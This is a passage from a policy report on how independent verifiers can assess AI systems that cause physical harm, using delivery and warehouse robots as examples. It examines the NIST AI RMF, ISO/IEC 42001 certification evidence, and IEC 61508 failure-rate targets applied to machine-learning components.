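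Manage 1.4 covers residual risk, the risk that remains after the company takes precautions, only for people who buy or use the system. This gap matters for robots because they can injure other people, such as the bus passengers in Tallinn, who had neither bought nor used the robot. A verifier can partly fill the gap with Map 5, which covers effects on individuals and communities generally.

The more serious difficulty is that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organizations should follow any limit set by regulations or industry guidelines and, where none exists, "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. This is sensible for a document that covers both film recommendations and power stations, because no single limit could suit both. NIST also admits that until people resolve how to set tolerances, a risk-management framework may not be "readily applicable"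 in some settings.

The framework comes closest to setting a fixed limit in its passage on unacceptable risk. If severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises organizations to stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. An IVO could adopt this as a minimum requirement, but it would have to decide what counts as severe.

NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, and the framework contains no certification scheme. It mentions certifications only when discussing the skills of people who operate AI systems. Private organizations can build their own schemes, as the RAI Institute has done with a certification program that incorporates the framework's concepts. A certificate from such a program certifies compliance with the program's requirements, so a buyer needs to read those as well as the NIST document.

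### Measure 2.6 applied to a delivery robot

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a sidewalk delivery robot meets Measure 2.6. NIST's *Measure*, the relevant part of the Playbook, suggests most of the evidence to request. Adapted to the robot, the list might be:

1. the company's written risk tolerance, and the hazards it covers;
2. results from simulations and street tests, including tests under stress, such as heavy rain or a crowded sidewalk;
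3. results from tests that recreate past incidents and near misses, which after Tallinn would include a crossing at night with an illuminated advertisement near the signal;
4. a record of the conditions in which the robot has failed safely;
5. evidence that staff monitor the robots in real time, and that they have rehearsed and timed their response to an incident;
6. counts of injuries, time out of service and operation outside the robot's limits;
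7. the company's continuing comparison of all these results with its tolerance.

For the fourth item, the auditor would want to see what the robot does if it loses sight of the signal halfway across a road. Stopping is usually the safe response for a small robot on a sidewalk, but stopping in the road may cause the accident it was meant to avoid.

Two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 robots that make 20 crossings a day, or 7.3 million crossings a year per company. Company A tolerates one injury per 2 million crossings, which allows three a year, and its robots injure three people that year. Company B tolerates one per 100,000, which allows 73, and its robots injure 60. Both companies have tested their robots thoroughly, rehearsed their incident plans and kept good records.

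Both companies comply with Measure 2.6, even though Company B's robots injure people 20 times as often. If Company A had injured one more person, it would have exceeded its own tolerance and failed, while Company B would still have passed with 60 injuries. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to set a high tolerance.

An auditor might object that one injury per 100,000 crossings isn't a "reasonable" tolerance. Company B could answer that most of the injuries were bruises, and that its robots replace couriers on mopeds, who hurt more people. The framework partly supports this answer. The Playbook describes weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice (under Manage 1.1), and the framework itself calls for a human baseline when AI replaces human work, though it says such comparisons are difficult to systematize. Two competent auditors could therefore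 read the text correctly and still disagree about whether to accept Company B's answer.

An audit against Measure 2.6 would still catch some bad companies. A company that doesn't count injuries, or has never tested what its robot does when a camera fails, would have trouble producing the evidence. The audit can therefore show whether a company measures its risks, but not whether those risks are low.

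Having someone other than the company set the tolerance would solve this problem. If the IVO allowed at most one injury per million crossings, Company A would pass and Company B would fail on the same evidence. The framework permits outside tolerances, since NIST expects regulators, industries and communities to influence them.

### Score on the four-part test

The AI RMF supplies none of the four parts of Virginia's test in full.

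| Part of the test | What the framework and Playbook provide | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | An instruction to the company to set its own | Missing |
| Metrics | Suggestions such as injuries, response times and time out of service, without exact definitions | Partial |
| Targets, data sources and methods | General advice on testing and documentation, but no target levels | Missing |
| Evaluation protocol | Regular evaluation and monitoring in use, but no interval or reporting format | Partial |

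The third row reflects a problem NIST acknowledged in 2023, when it described a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. On the fourth row, the framework does call for assessors who are independent or at least weren't front-line developers of the system. But a company can meet this requirement with its own staff, so an IVO would have to specify outside assessment.

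There is also little evidence that following the framework prevents injuries. When NIST published it, the agency left measuring its effectiveness, and working out how to do so, to future work. An IVO can reasonably say that the framework's practices ought to reduce risk, but it shouldn't promise an applicant's customers a lower injury rate on that basis.

### Reasons to use it anyway

The AI RMF's main practical advantage is that it covers every route by which AI causes physical harm. Map 5.1 applies to both a robot arm and a chatbot that gives a wrong dose, whereas a force limit applies only to the arm. An IVO can therefore assess many kinds of system under the same headings, adding the appropriate product standard or test for each under Measure 2.6. NIST encourages this by advising that AI safety work draw on fields such as transportation and healthcare and align with their existing standards.

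The framework also gives developers, operators and auditors a common vocabulary. If a robot maker and a delivery company both organize their records by the framework's subcategories, an auditor can find the maker's residual risks under Manage 1.4 and check whether the delivery company took them into account. Anyone can read the document for free, including an injured person's lawyer.

The framework is also widely used. In January 2025, NIST (2025) listed Japanese and Arabic translations and a human rights profile written by the US State Department. A crosswalk matches the framework's subcategories with the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, so companies don't have to prepare two unrelated sets of records. Wide use lowers the cost of an audit but doesn't make the framework a good test of safety.

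Profiles are the most promising way to add what the framework lacks. NIST distinguishes a current profile, which describes how an organization manages its risks now, from a target profile, which describes the outcomes it needs to reach. NIST prescribes no template, and other bodies can write profiles, as the State Department has done. An IVO could write a target profile for sidewalk robots that keeps the wording of Measure 2.6 and adds a maximum injury rate, a test at a signal-controlled crossing and a monthly report.

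That profile would then be the real benchmark, and the certificate should name it, because a city council would learn almost nothing about the injury rate from the words "Verified against the NIST AI RMF."

### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has begun work on a profile that comes closer to physical safety. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page document dated 7 April, outlines the profile, which is for organizations that run critical infrastructure. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives energy, water and transportation as examples of sectors involved.

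The profile would point operators to risk-management practices and help them pass their requirements on to developers and suppliers. This would help a water company that buys AI software to control its valves, since the vendor may never have asked what a valve should do when the software fails.

The note is much more specific about engineering than the AI RMF itself. Its examples include robots and vehicles with several types of sensor, redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers". A deterministic controller always responds the same way to the same inputs, so a tester could disconnect a sensor, see whether the robot stops, and expect the same result next time. Other examples are systems that lose performance gradually in bad conditions while alerting a human supervisor, and systems that monitor for changes that take them outside the conditions in which they were verified.

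A verifier could check whether a product has these features, but not yet whether they work well enough, because the note contains no failure rates, response times or risk tolerances. The note falls short of Guide 51's guidance on performance standards, although it includes examples of control measures and a commitment to support rigorous testing. Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", but these are steps for the organizations involved to take.

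The final profile could go further than the note. NIST has set up a community of interest to gather advice and asked which existing standards the profile should align with. If the profile refers operators to engineering standards that already contain numerical requirements, an IVO could verify against those. The IVO would have to write the requirements itself if the profile only repeats the note's list of desirable features.

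NIST's recent work on testing also leaves the choice of test to the user. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that sets out a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. An IVO could use the method to design a test for robots at crossings, but another IVO might use it to design a different test, and their results might not be comparable.

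### Which version to cite

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies' risk staff, NIST had not published version 1.1 by March 2026, and the four functions were to stay. NIST describes the revised version as "in progress" on its AI Resource Center website and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

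The deletions that the White House ordered could affect an IVO's paperwork, even though they don't concern Measure 2.6. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, but it also has a subcategory on human oversight of AI systems, so NIST might reword or renumber parts of it. NIST numbers minor revisions 1.1, 1.2 and so on, and a major revision would start a new generation, 2.0. NIST also expects to hold a formal review, with public input, by 2028.

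The framework's name could change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some still use the old term. NIST's main page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but on 30 September it still listed the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework. An IVO should therefore identify the framework on its certificate by publication number and date (NIST AI 100-1, January 2023), list the subcategories it checked, and give the source of the risk tolerance. It should also state whether the certificate stays valid when NIST publishes the next version.

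## Certifying the organization under ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an auditor can fail a company for not meeting them. ISO and IEC published the standard at the end of 2023 for organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. Because it is a management-system standard, its value for preventing injuries depends on whether well-managed companies hurt fewer people. There is some evidence on this from older management standards, and much of it is encouraging, but it concerns factories and building sites.

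### What the clauses cover

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Their structure is similar to that of ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company certified under either standard can extend its existing system. DNV, which sells certification, makes this point in *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*. The table gives examples of questions an auditor might ask the operator of a delivery robot.

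| Clause | Subject | Possible question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The organization's context, and the scope of its management system | Does the scope include robots on the street, or only the software team? |
| 5 | Leadership, an AI policy, and roles | Who can take the whole fleet off the road? |
| 6 | Planning: risk assessment, risk treatment, impact assessment and objectives | Did the company consider passengers in vehicles that brake for a robot? |
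| 7 | Resources, competence, awareness, communication and control of documents | Have the remote supervisors practised handling a stranded robot? |
| 8 | Operation: carrying out the assessments and treatments | Did the company repeat its risk assessment before entering a new city? |
| 9 | Monitoring, internal audit and management review | Do senior managers see the number of red-light entries? |
| 10 | Corrective action and continual improvement | After the last red-light entry, did staff find the cause and fix it? |

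Risk treatment is what the company decides to do about a risk it has found, such as rerouting robots away from a difficult junction. The impact assessment considers how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. The two overlap considerably for physical harm, but the impact assessment makes it harder for a company to consider only the risks to itself, such as lawsuits and lost contracts.

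The company still sets its own objectives and judges its own risks. Company B could therefore hold the same certificate as Company A, despite a far higher injury rate, if it had met its own objectives and investigated each injury.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are specific measures such as keeping event logs. A company does not have to use them all. It writes a statement of applicability, in which it justifies using or leaving out each control.

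NIST's crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 shows what the controls cover. They fall into nine groups:

- AI policy;
- roles, and a way for staff to report concerns;
- resources, including data, tools, computing and people;
- assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society;
- the system's life cycle, from its specification to its monitoring in use;
- the quality, origin and preparation of data;
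- information for users and other interested parties, including news of incidents;
- responsible and intended use;
- suppliers, customers and the division of responsibility among them.

The life-cycle group matters most for preventing injuries. It covers requirements and specification, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, technical documentation, and event logs. An auditor can check that a company tests its robots against their specification, but the company writes that specification itself.

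A verifier should ask for the statement of applicability along with the certificate, because two certified companies may be using different controls. For example, if an operator had excluded event logs by arguing that its robots were low-risk, an investigator might have no evidence to settle a dispute like the one over whether the Tallinn robot left the scene. The auditor has to judge whether the operator's justification is good enough, so a lenient auditor can let an operator leave out controls it needs.

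### What ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 add

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is one of two companion documents that help with the assessments. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) describes it as guidance on managing risks specific to AI and on building risk management into an organization's ordinary work. It can help a company do the work that clauses 6 and 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 call for. Because it is guidance, a verifier can't fail a company for departing from it.

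ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which uses a draft of the standard, shows that it covers a system's intended and unintended uses, reasonably foreseeable misuse, possible failures, benefits and harms, as well as where people will use the system and who has an interest in it. The standard also covers when to do an assessment, who approves it and when to review it. For a delivery robot, an assessor would naturally record an illuminated advertisement behind a traffic signal under the heading on the "complexity and constraints" of the deployment environment.

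The crosswalk has no match in ISO/IEC 42005 for eight of the AI RMF's 19 categories. These include Measure 1, on choosing appropriate methods and metrics, and all four categories of Manage, on what to do about risks. The company can therefore use an impact assessment to identify the bus passengers as people who might get hurt, but it needs another document to decide how to count red-light entries and how many to allow.

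### The overlap with NIST's framework

NIST's crosswalk matches each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories to at least one clause or control in ISO/IEC 42001. But a match only means that two passages deal with related subjects, and some matches are loose. The table shows the matches that matter most for physical harm.

| AI RMF subcategory | Matches in ISO/IEC 42001 | Consequence for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
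| Map 1.5: risk tolerance determined and documented | The general clause on planning for risk (6.1.1) | The tolerance still has to come from somewhere else |
| Measure 2.6: system demonstrated to be safe and able to fail safely | Risk assessment, verification and validation, monitoring, event logs | None of the matching titles mentions safety or safe failure |
| Manage 1.4: residual risks to buyers and end users documented | Impact on individuals and groups, technical documentation, information for users | ISO/IEC 42001 is better here, because "individuals" can include bystanders |
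| Manage 2.4: means to deactivate the system | Intended use, responsible design, documentation | The auditor should still ask to see the robot switched off |
| Manage 4.3: incidents communicated and tracked | Monitoring, information for interested parties, management review | Senior managers' review papers should include incidents |

The crosswalk also has a few misprints, such as labeling control B.2.2 "AI policy" in one place and "Customers" in another. An IVO that uses the crosswalk to prepare an audit should check every entry against the published standard.

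ISO/IEC 42001 does little better than NIST's framework on the first three parts of Virginia's test, because the company sets the acceptable risk, the metrics and the targets. It does better on the fourth part, the evaluation protocol, because it requires internal audits and management reviews, which an outside certifier returns to check.

### From application to surveillance audit

For a robot fleet operator seeking a certificate, the process DNV describes begins with senior managers deciding why they want an AI management system. The company then gets the standard, plans the work, maps its main processes, trains staff and writes any missing procedures. It also runs an internal audit and a management review, which should find the obvious faults before an outside auditor does.

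The company then applies to a certifier. The two must agree on the scope, and the certifier needs auditors who understand the activities within it. A state could require the certifier to be accredited against both ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, the AI-specific one. An auditor who knows information security well might not notice that a robot operator's risk assessment omits people inside vehicles, so an IVO should ask who did the audit as well as who issued the certificate.

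The auditors compare the company's documents with the standard, then interview staff and check records to see whether people follow the documents. The company must correct any nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, that the auditors find. A certificate is not permanent, and the certifier returns for surveillance audits to see whether the system still works. For the robot operator, the last serious incident would probably be the most revealing item at a surveillance audit. The auditor could follow it from the robot's log to the investigation, the change in software or route, and the managers' review of whether the change had worked.

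### Reading the scope of a certificate

The scope statement is the most important sentence on a certificate and usually the easiest to overlook. A hypothetical example is: "The AI management system covering the design and development of navigation software at the company's Helsinki office."

The scope covers design and development, so it leaves out running the fleet, supervising robots remotely and responding to accidents. It names one office, so the auditors may never have visited the Tallinn depot. It covers navigation software, but the program that recognizes traffic signals may belong to another team or a supplier. A city council in Tallinn could easily miss these limits and assume that the robots on its streets come from a certified operation. Clause 4.3 lets the organization determine the scope, so the company could narrow it in this way without breaking any rule.

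The council should check that the certificate's scope covers the activity that could hurt someone. It should also check the expiry date, the version of the statement of applicability, whether the certifier was accredited to certify against this standard, and which legal entity is named, since a parent company's certificate may not cover the subsidiary that runs the robots.

Even if its scope covers everything, the certificate establishes only that the company had a working management system at the time of the audit, not how often a robot enters a crossing on red. A DNV white paper describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a "process governance tool" and contrasts it with the "marked product focus" of the EU's AI Act. The paper also says certification can demonstrate the trustworthiness of a company's AI systems as well as its processes, but an audit of processes cannot support the claim about the systems.

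### Do certified companies injure fewer people?

The best evidence comes from certificates for occupational health and safety, which concern a company's own workers. The main international standard used to be OHSAS 18001, and ISO published its successor, ISO 45001, in 2018. Both require processes but set no limit on injuries, so they are a fair test of the approach ISO/IEC 42001 takes.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their sample had roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, a promotional report from BSI, another certifier. Viswanathan et al. found that the standard attracted workplaces that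 already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This selection effect would make certified workplaces look safer even if the certificate did nothing.

To get around it, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group, a method known as difference-in-differences. In an invented example, injuries fall from ten a year to six at certified workplaces and from 12 to nine at their matches. The matches improved by a quarter without a certificate, so the certified group would probably have reached 7.5 anyway. The estimated effect of certification is therefore the further drop from 7.5 to six, or 20%. The researchers' actual estimate was also a 20% reduction for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties.

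This is a respectable result, but matching can't remove every selection problem. A company may hire an energetic safety director and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the certificate's estimated effect would then include the effect of the director's work.

A buyer choosing between two suppliers can use the certificate as a sign of safety whether or not certification made the supplier safer, but a state that wants fewer injuries needs certification itself to make companies safer. If the state attaches a safe harbor to the certificate, careless companies will have a strong reason to apply, so the certificate may become a less reliable sign of safety than it was when only careful companies applied.

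Canadian studies find effects of varying size. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones. The rate of injuries that required time off work fell 28% further in the certified firms (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%). The rate of milder injuries did not change relative to the uncertified firms. It should have risen if certified firms had only been relabelling serious injuries as mild ones, so relabelling is probably not the main explanation. But Macpherson and McLeod found no effect outside construction and warn that selection may account for some of the effect within it.

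A different program in the same province had nearly the opposite pattern. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months. When COVID-19 claims were excluded, injuries that required time off work fell 19% further in participating manufacturers than in similar firms, but construction companies showed no clear benefit. The program pays firms as they make progress and doesn't require them to finish, so it is not quite comparable with certification. It is still hard to predict the effect on robot operators from these two studies, because it is unclear which industry to use as the model.

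In British Columbia and Alberta, certified firms reduced their rates of injuries requiring time off work by 12% to 14% more than other firms, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Injury rates also differed between certified firms with high and low audit scores. An IVO could easily apply this finding by publishing a company's audit score and list of nonconformities, instead of only the fact that the company passed.

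Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between 652 certified Korean factories and 652 similar uncertified ones. The certified factories scored higher on questions about management's commitment to safety (4.36 against 4.18 on a five-point scale). Joo and Baek suggest that companies may use the certificate largely as a symbol. They may be right, but their data can't establish this. The certified factories averaged 27% fewer injuries a year (0.24 against 0.33), and with so few injuries per factory, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The survey also covered a single point in time, so it could not show whether either group had improved.

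Other results suggest that safety gains depend on the quality of management. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed US manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification, especially in complex operations. Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, found that enforcing rules on safety committees helped well-managed factories in Bangladesh but not badly managed ones. If ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way, it will do the least for badly managed companies, which are the ones people worry about most.

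ISO 9001 is further from workplace safety, but the research on it shows how hard it is to rule out selection effects. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 California companies and found that adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. In one of their models, adopters' risk of closing was about 5% of that of similar companies. The standard itself is unlikely to account for all of that difference. Levine and Toffel checked whether adopters had started out in better financial health and found similar credit scores, so if selection explains the difference, it works through something that credit scores don't capture.

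The matching also left the two groups with different trends in injury costs. In the years before adoption, these costs had risen by roughly 25% at the adopters and fallen by about 4% at the matched companies. This difference could bias a comparison of later injury costs in either direction. If the adopters' rise was temporary, their costs would tend to fall back even without ISO 9001, but if their work was becoming more dangerous, the trend could hide a real benefit.

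Random assignment avoids most of these problems. California's workplace safety agency inspected some workplaces chosen at random, and the inspections cut injury claims by 9.4%, according to ISHN's *Study* (2012). Government inspectors examined the workplaces themselves, so the result supports outside checking in general more than it supports certificates for management systems.

Together, the studies make it plausible that a serious management-system audit reduces injuries among a company's own workers, perhaps by 10% to 25% when it has any effect. I expect ISO/IEC 42001 to do less for people outside the company. An employer usually learns about a worker's injury and often pays for it through insurance. But a robot operator may never hear that a passenger fell on a bus two cars behind the robot, and a chatbot maker is even less likely to hear that someone took the wrong dose of a medicine.

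### How to test ISO/IEC 42001 itself

In a January 2026 report for NIST, Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote that research on the effects of standards for emerging technologies such as AI is "even more scarce or nonexistent" than research on other standards. The report, which does not necessarily reflect NIST's views, proposes a way to fill the gap.

The evaluator starts with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the standard is supposed to produce its result. For ISO/IEC 42001 and delivery robots, certification might lead to better incident reviews, then fewer red-light entries, and finally fewer injuries. Writing out these steps helps the evaluator decide what to measure at each one. If injuries don't fall, the data can show whether companies held no reviews or held them and learned nothing.

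The evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Lane recommends comparing changes in two groups, as the injury studies do, because companies that choose a voluntary standard probably differ from those that don't. The comparison group could also use a different standard, which may be more useful to an IVO because it has to choose between benchmarks. Ideally, data collection starts before anyone adopts the standard, and outsiders run the evaluation.

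Lane accepts that some evaluations will be impossible because there are too few cases or too many other things changing at once. With robots, the shortage of cases quickly becomes a problem. Suppose an uncertified fleet of 1,000 robots injures three people a year, like Company A's, and certification cuts injuries by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual level of statistical significance, a simple comparison would need about 350 injuries in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one. This would require observing roughly 120 such fleets in each group for a year. Measuring red-light entries would be much quicker, provided that they still predict injuries.

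### How certifiers fail

All of this assumes that auditors do their job and check the right things. In the PIP breast-implant case, auditors examined the manufacturer's quality system but not the silicone in the implants. Similarly, an auditor could find a robot operator's test reports in order while the robots on the street carry a cheaper camera than the one in the reports. An IVO can reduce this risk by picking a robot from the street without notice and comparing its parts and software with the records.

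Certifiers also have a reason to be lenient, because the company they audit usually pays them and, even under SB 813's rule on fees, can hire a more lenient certifier next time. An experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how environmental auditors were chosen, paid and checked. A state that licenses IVOs could change the same things by assigning an IVO to each applicant at random, paying it from a fund to which every applicant contributes, and having a second IVO repeat some of the work without telling the first which audits will be checked. Companies would object, with some reason, to losing their choice of auditor, since few IVOs are likely to understand both delivery robots and medical software. Assigning IVOs at random from those qualified for the applicant's product would address most of that objection.

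### What a process audit can catch

PIP is a reason to test products, but companies still need to be audited. Suppose a robot enters on red once in 100,000 crossings, ten times the limit in the earlier example. A tester who watches 1,000 crossings has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen, so the robot will almost certainly pass. The operator's logs might contain 70 cases of it from the past year. An auditor who asks to see them, and what the company did about each one, can find a fault that the test would have missed.

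A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the operator updates its software every two weeks, a result from March may be of little use for judging the robots in June. An auditor can check whether the operator retests after each update, who can block a release, and whether anyone has ever blocked one. The auditor can also check what happens when a supplier replaces a sensor, or when an engineer reports a concern and gets no reply.

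An IVO therefore has good reason to combine a product test, which shows whether the robot meets a limit, with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The audit shows whether the company would notice if the robot stopped meeting that limit.

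## Setting failure-rate targets for safety functions that use AI

A product test needs a limit to test against, and neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies one. Functional-safety engineers calculate one using a method from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. They start with an acceptable level of risk and derive a maximum failure rate for one safety function, such as stopping a warehouse truck when somebody is in its way. The method works well for relays and pressure switches, but much less well for a camera model that learned to recognize people from examples.

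### From a hazard to a number

Suppose a company wants to run driverless trucks in a warehouse where people also work. An engineer following IEC 61508 would go through roughly these steps:

1. Identify the hazard, which here is a moving truck with a person in its path.
2. Estimate the severity. A loaded truck can break a leg or kill, so the engineer plans for serious injury.
3. Estimate exposure, meaning how often people get in the truck's way, and how likely they are to escape if it doesn't stop.
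4. Choose the safety function: detect the person and stop in time.
5. Assign that function a maximum rate of dangerous failures.

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when somebody needs it. A fault that stops the truck unnecessarily is a nuisance, but it doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

Suppose the acceptable risk is one serious injury in 10 million hours of truck operation, and a failed stop function seriously injures someone one time in five. In the other cases, the person steps aside or the truck is moving slowly. The maximum failure rate is the acceptable injury rate divided by the chance that a failure causes an injury. The function may therefore fail dangerously at most five times in 10 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

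The acceptable risk and the share of failures that injure someone both need checking. If half of failures actually injure someone, the function may fail only twice in 10 million hours. IEC 61508 doesn't set the acceptable risk, so the IVO should set it, as it should under NIST's framework. The IVO should also account for fleet size, since 1,000 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year and exactly meet the target will seriously injure somebody about every two years.

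Engineers often lack the data for this calculation, so Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), also illustrates qualitative methods. In a risk graph, for example, the engineer picks categories for severity, exposure and the chance of escape, then reads off the result. Two engineers can easily pick different categories, so a verifier should ask for the reason for each choice.

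### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups failure-rate targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the levels for functions that operate continuously or are needed more than once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | The function must fail less often than |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Once in 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Once in 1 million hours (114 years) |
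| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Once in 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Once in 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

The truck's target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour falls in SIL 2. A stop function with 9 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would also be in SIL 2, but it would injure people almost twice as often as the company said it would tolerate. A criterion should therefore state the failure rate as well as the SIL.

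Some functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, are needed once a year or less. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, explains that engineers judge these instead by the average probability that the function fails when needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, reproduces a table in which a SIL 2 function of this kind fails on fewer than one demand in 100, and a SIL 3 function on fewer than one in 1,000.

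The target applies to the whole chain of parts that carry out the function. The industrial controls maker Schneider Electric tells customers to add up the parts' failure rates and compare the total with the limit. If the truck's brakes and controller together fail dangerously twice in 10 million hours, the sensor may fail dangerously at most three times in the same period. A SIL 2 rating on the sensor's data sheet therefore doesn't guarantee that the truck's stop function meets SIL 2.

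To meet a level, a safety function must satisfy two conditions besides a low failure rate, according to ABB, another equipment maker. The first limits how far the design may depend on parts that can fail without warning. The second, systematic capability, requires design methods strict enough to prevent mistakes. This second condition causes the most trouble for AI, because when a model overlooks someone, usually no part has broken.

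### A camera model measured against the target

Suppose the truck detects people with a camera and a machine-learning model that misses one person in 10,000. If the truck encounters someone in its path every ten hours, it encounters a million people in 10 million hours, and the model misses 100 of them. That is 20 times the five dangerous failures the target allows. The model's rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is slightly too high even for SIL 1.

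To meet the target, the model could miss at most one person in 200,000, or about one in 333,000 after allowing for failures of the brakes and controller.

A supplier may quote a much better figure by counting images instead of people. At ten images a second, a person in view for three seconds appears in 30 images. If the model's errors were independent, even a model that was wrong on one image in ten would practically never miss someone 30 times in a row. But a person crouching in a dark coat looks much the same in all 30 images, so the model may well miss them every time. The verifier needs the number of people the model missed, including those it recognized too late for the truck to stop.

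The result also depends on how often people cross the truck's path in a given warehouse. If someone crosses every six minutes, the same model misses 100 times as many people per hour. A certificate should therefore list the assumed number of encounters per hour among the operating conditions.

### Why learned components fit these standards badly

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that the car industry's version of IEC 61508 assumes engineers can fully specify what a component does, and that machine learning breaks this assumption. The most thorough treatment of the problem is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

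A designer can specify that an ordinary sensor must detect any object wider than 70 mm within four metres, and a tester can check exactly that. Nobody can write an equally complete description of what a person looks like to a camera, so the developer collects pictures to serve as the specification. If none of them shows a person carrying a large box, the model may never learn to recognize one, and the tester has no written requirement in which to find the error.

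A learned component is also difficult to repair one fault at a time. Engineers normally give each hazard its own precaution and test each precaution separately. But when a developer retrains a model with added pictures of people carrying boxes, the model may get worse at recognizing people who are crouching. The tester then has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one.

Failure rates per hour suit hardware because parts wear out or break at unpredictable times. A model's error is usually a design fault, so the same image produces the same mistake every time. Installing a spare, the usual remedy for hardware failures, works best when the two parts fail independently. If two relays each fail on one demand in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on one in a million. Two copies of the same vision model miss the same people, so the second adds no protection. TR 5469 therefore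 recommends diversity, through different teams, training data or types of sensor, though even different models may have difficulty detecting the same people.

Finally, the error rate changes when the data changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one worker in 100 starts wearing a new uniform, and the model misses one in 100 of those workers. That adds one miss per 10,000 people, which doubles the truck's original miss rate. The model may not give any warning, because models of this kind often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

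Comparing a model's miss rate with the numbers in the SIL table is therefore a stretch, because engineers normally use those numbers for random hardware faults. The comparison is still worth making, since a systematic error can injure a worker just as badly as a random fault. TR 5469 partly supports it by deriving acceptable error rates for the model from the system's failure-rate targets. But a low miss rate in testing holds only for people and conditions like those in the test.

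### Classes of AI and levels of use

TR 5469 proposes that engineers classify an AI component in two ways before deciding how to verify it. One is by its role. The truck examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The camera model that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model that reports a dirty lens |
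| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the truck meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Stock-counting software on a separate computer |

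The other classification groups AI technology by how well engineers can verify it. They can develop and review Class I AI entirely under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. One product can contain several classes. The code libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

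At level D, existing methods are enough for any class, because the AI can't interfere with the safety function. At every other level, Class I can follow existing standards and Class II needs additional requirements. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III at those levels when they published the report. The scheme covers a model at levels A1 to C only if it has stopped learning before anyone uses it, so it doesn't cover a truck whose camera model keeps learning in the warehouse.

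For Class II, much of the extra work concerns test data. The verifier of the truck's camera model could ask four questions adapted from the report:

- Does the test data include every dangerous situation that the hazard analysis found?
- Does it cover the reasonable variations of each one, such as different clothing, lighting and posture?
- Is there enough data, given the failure rate the model has to meet?
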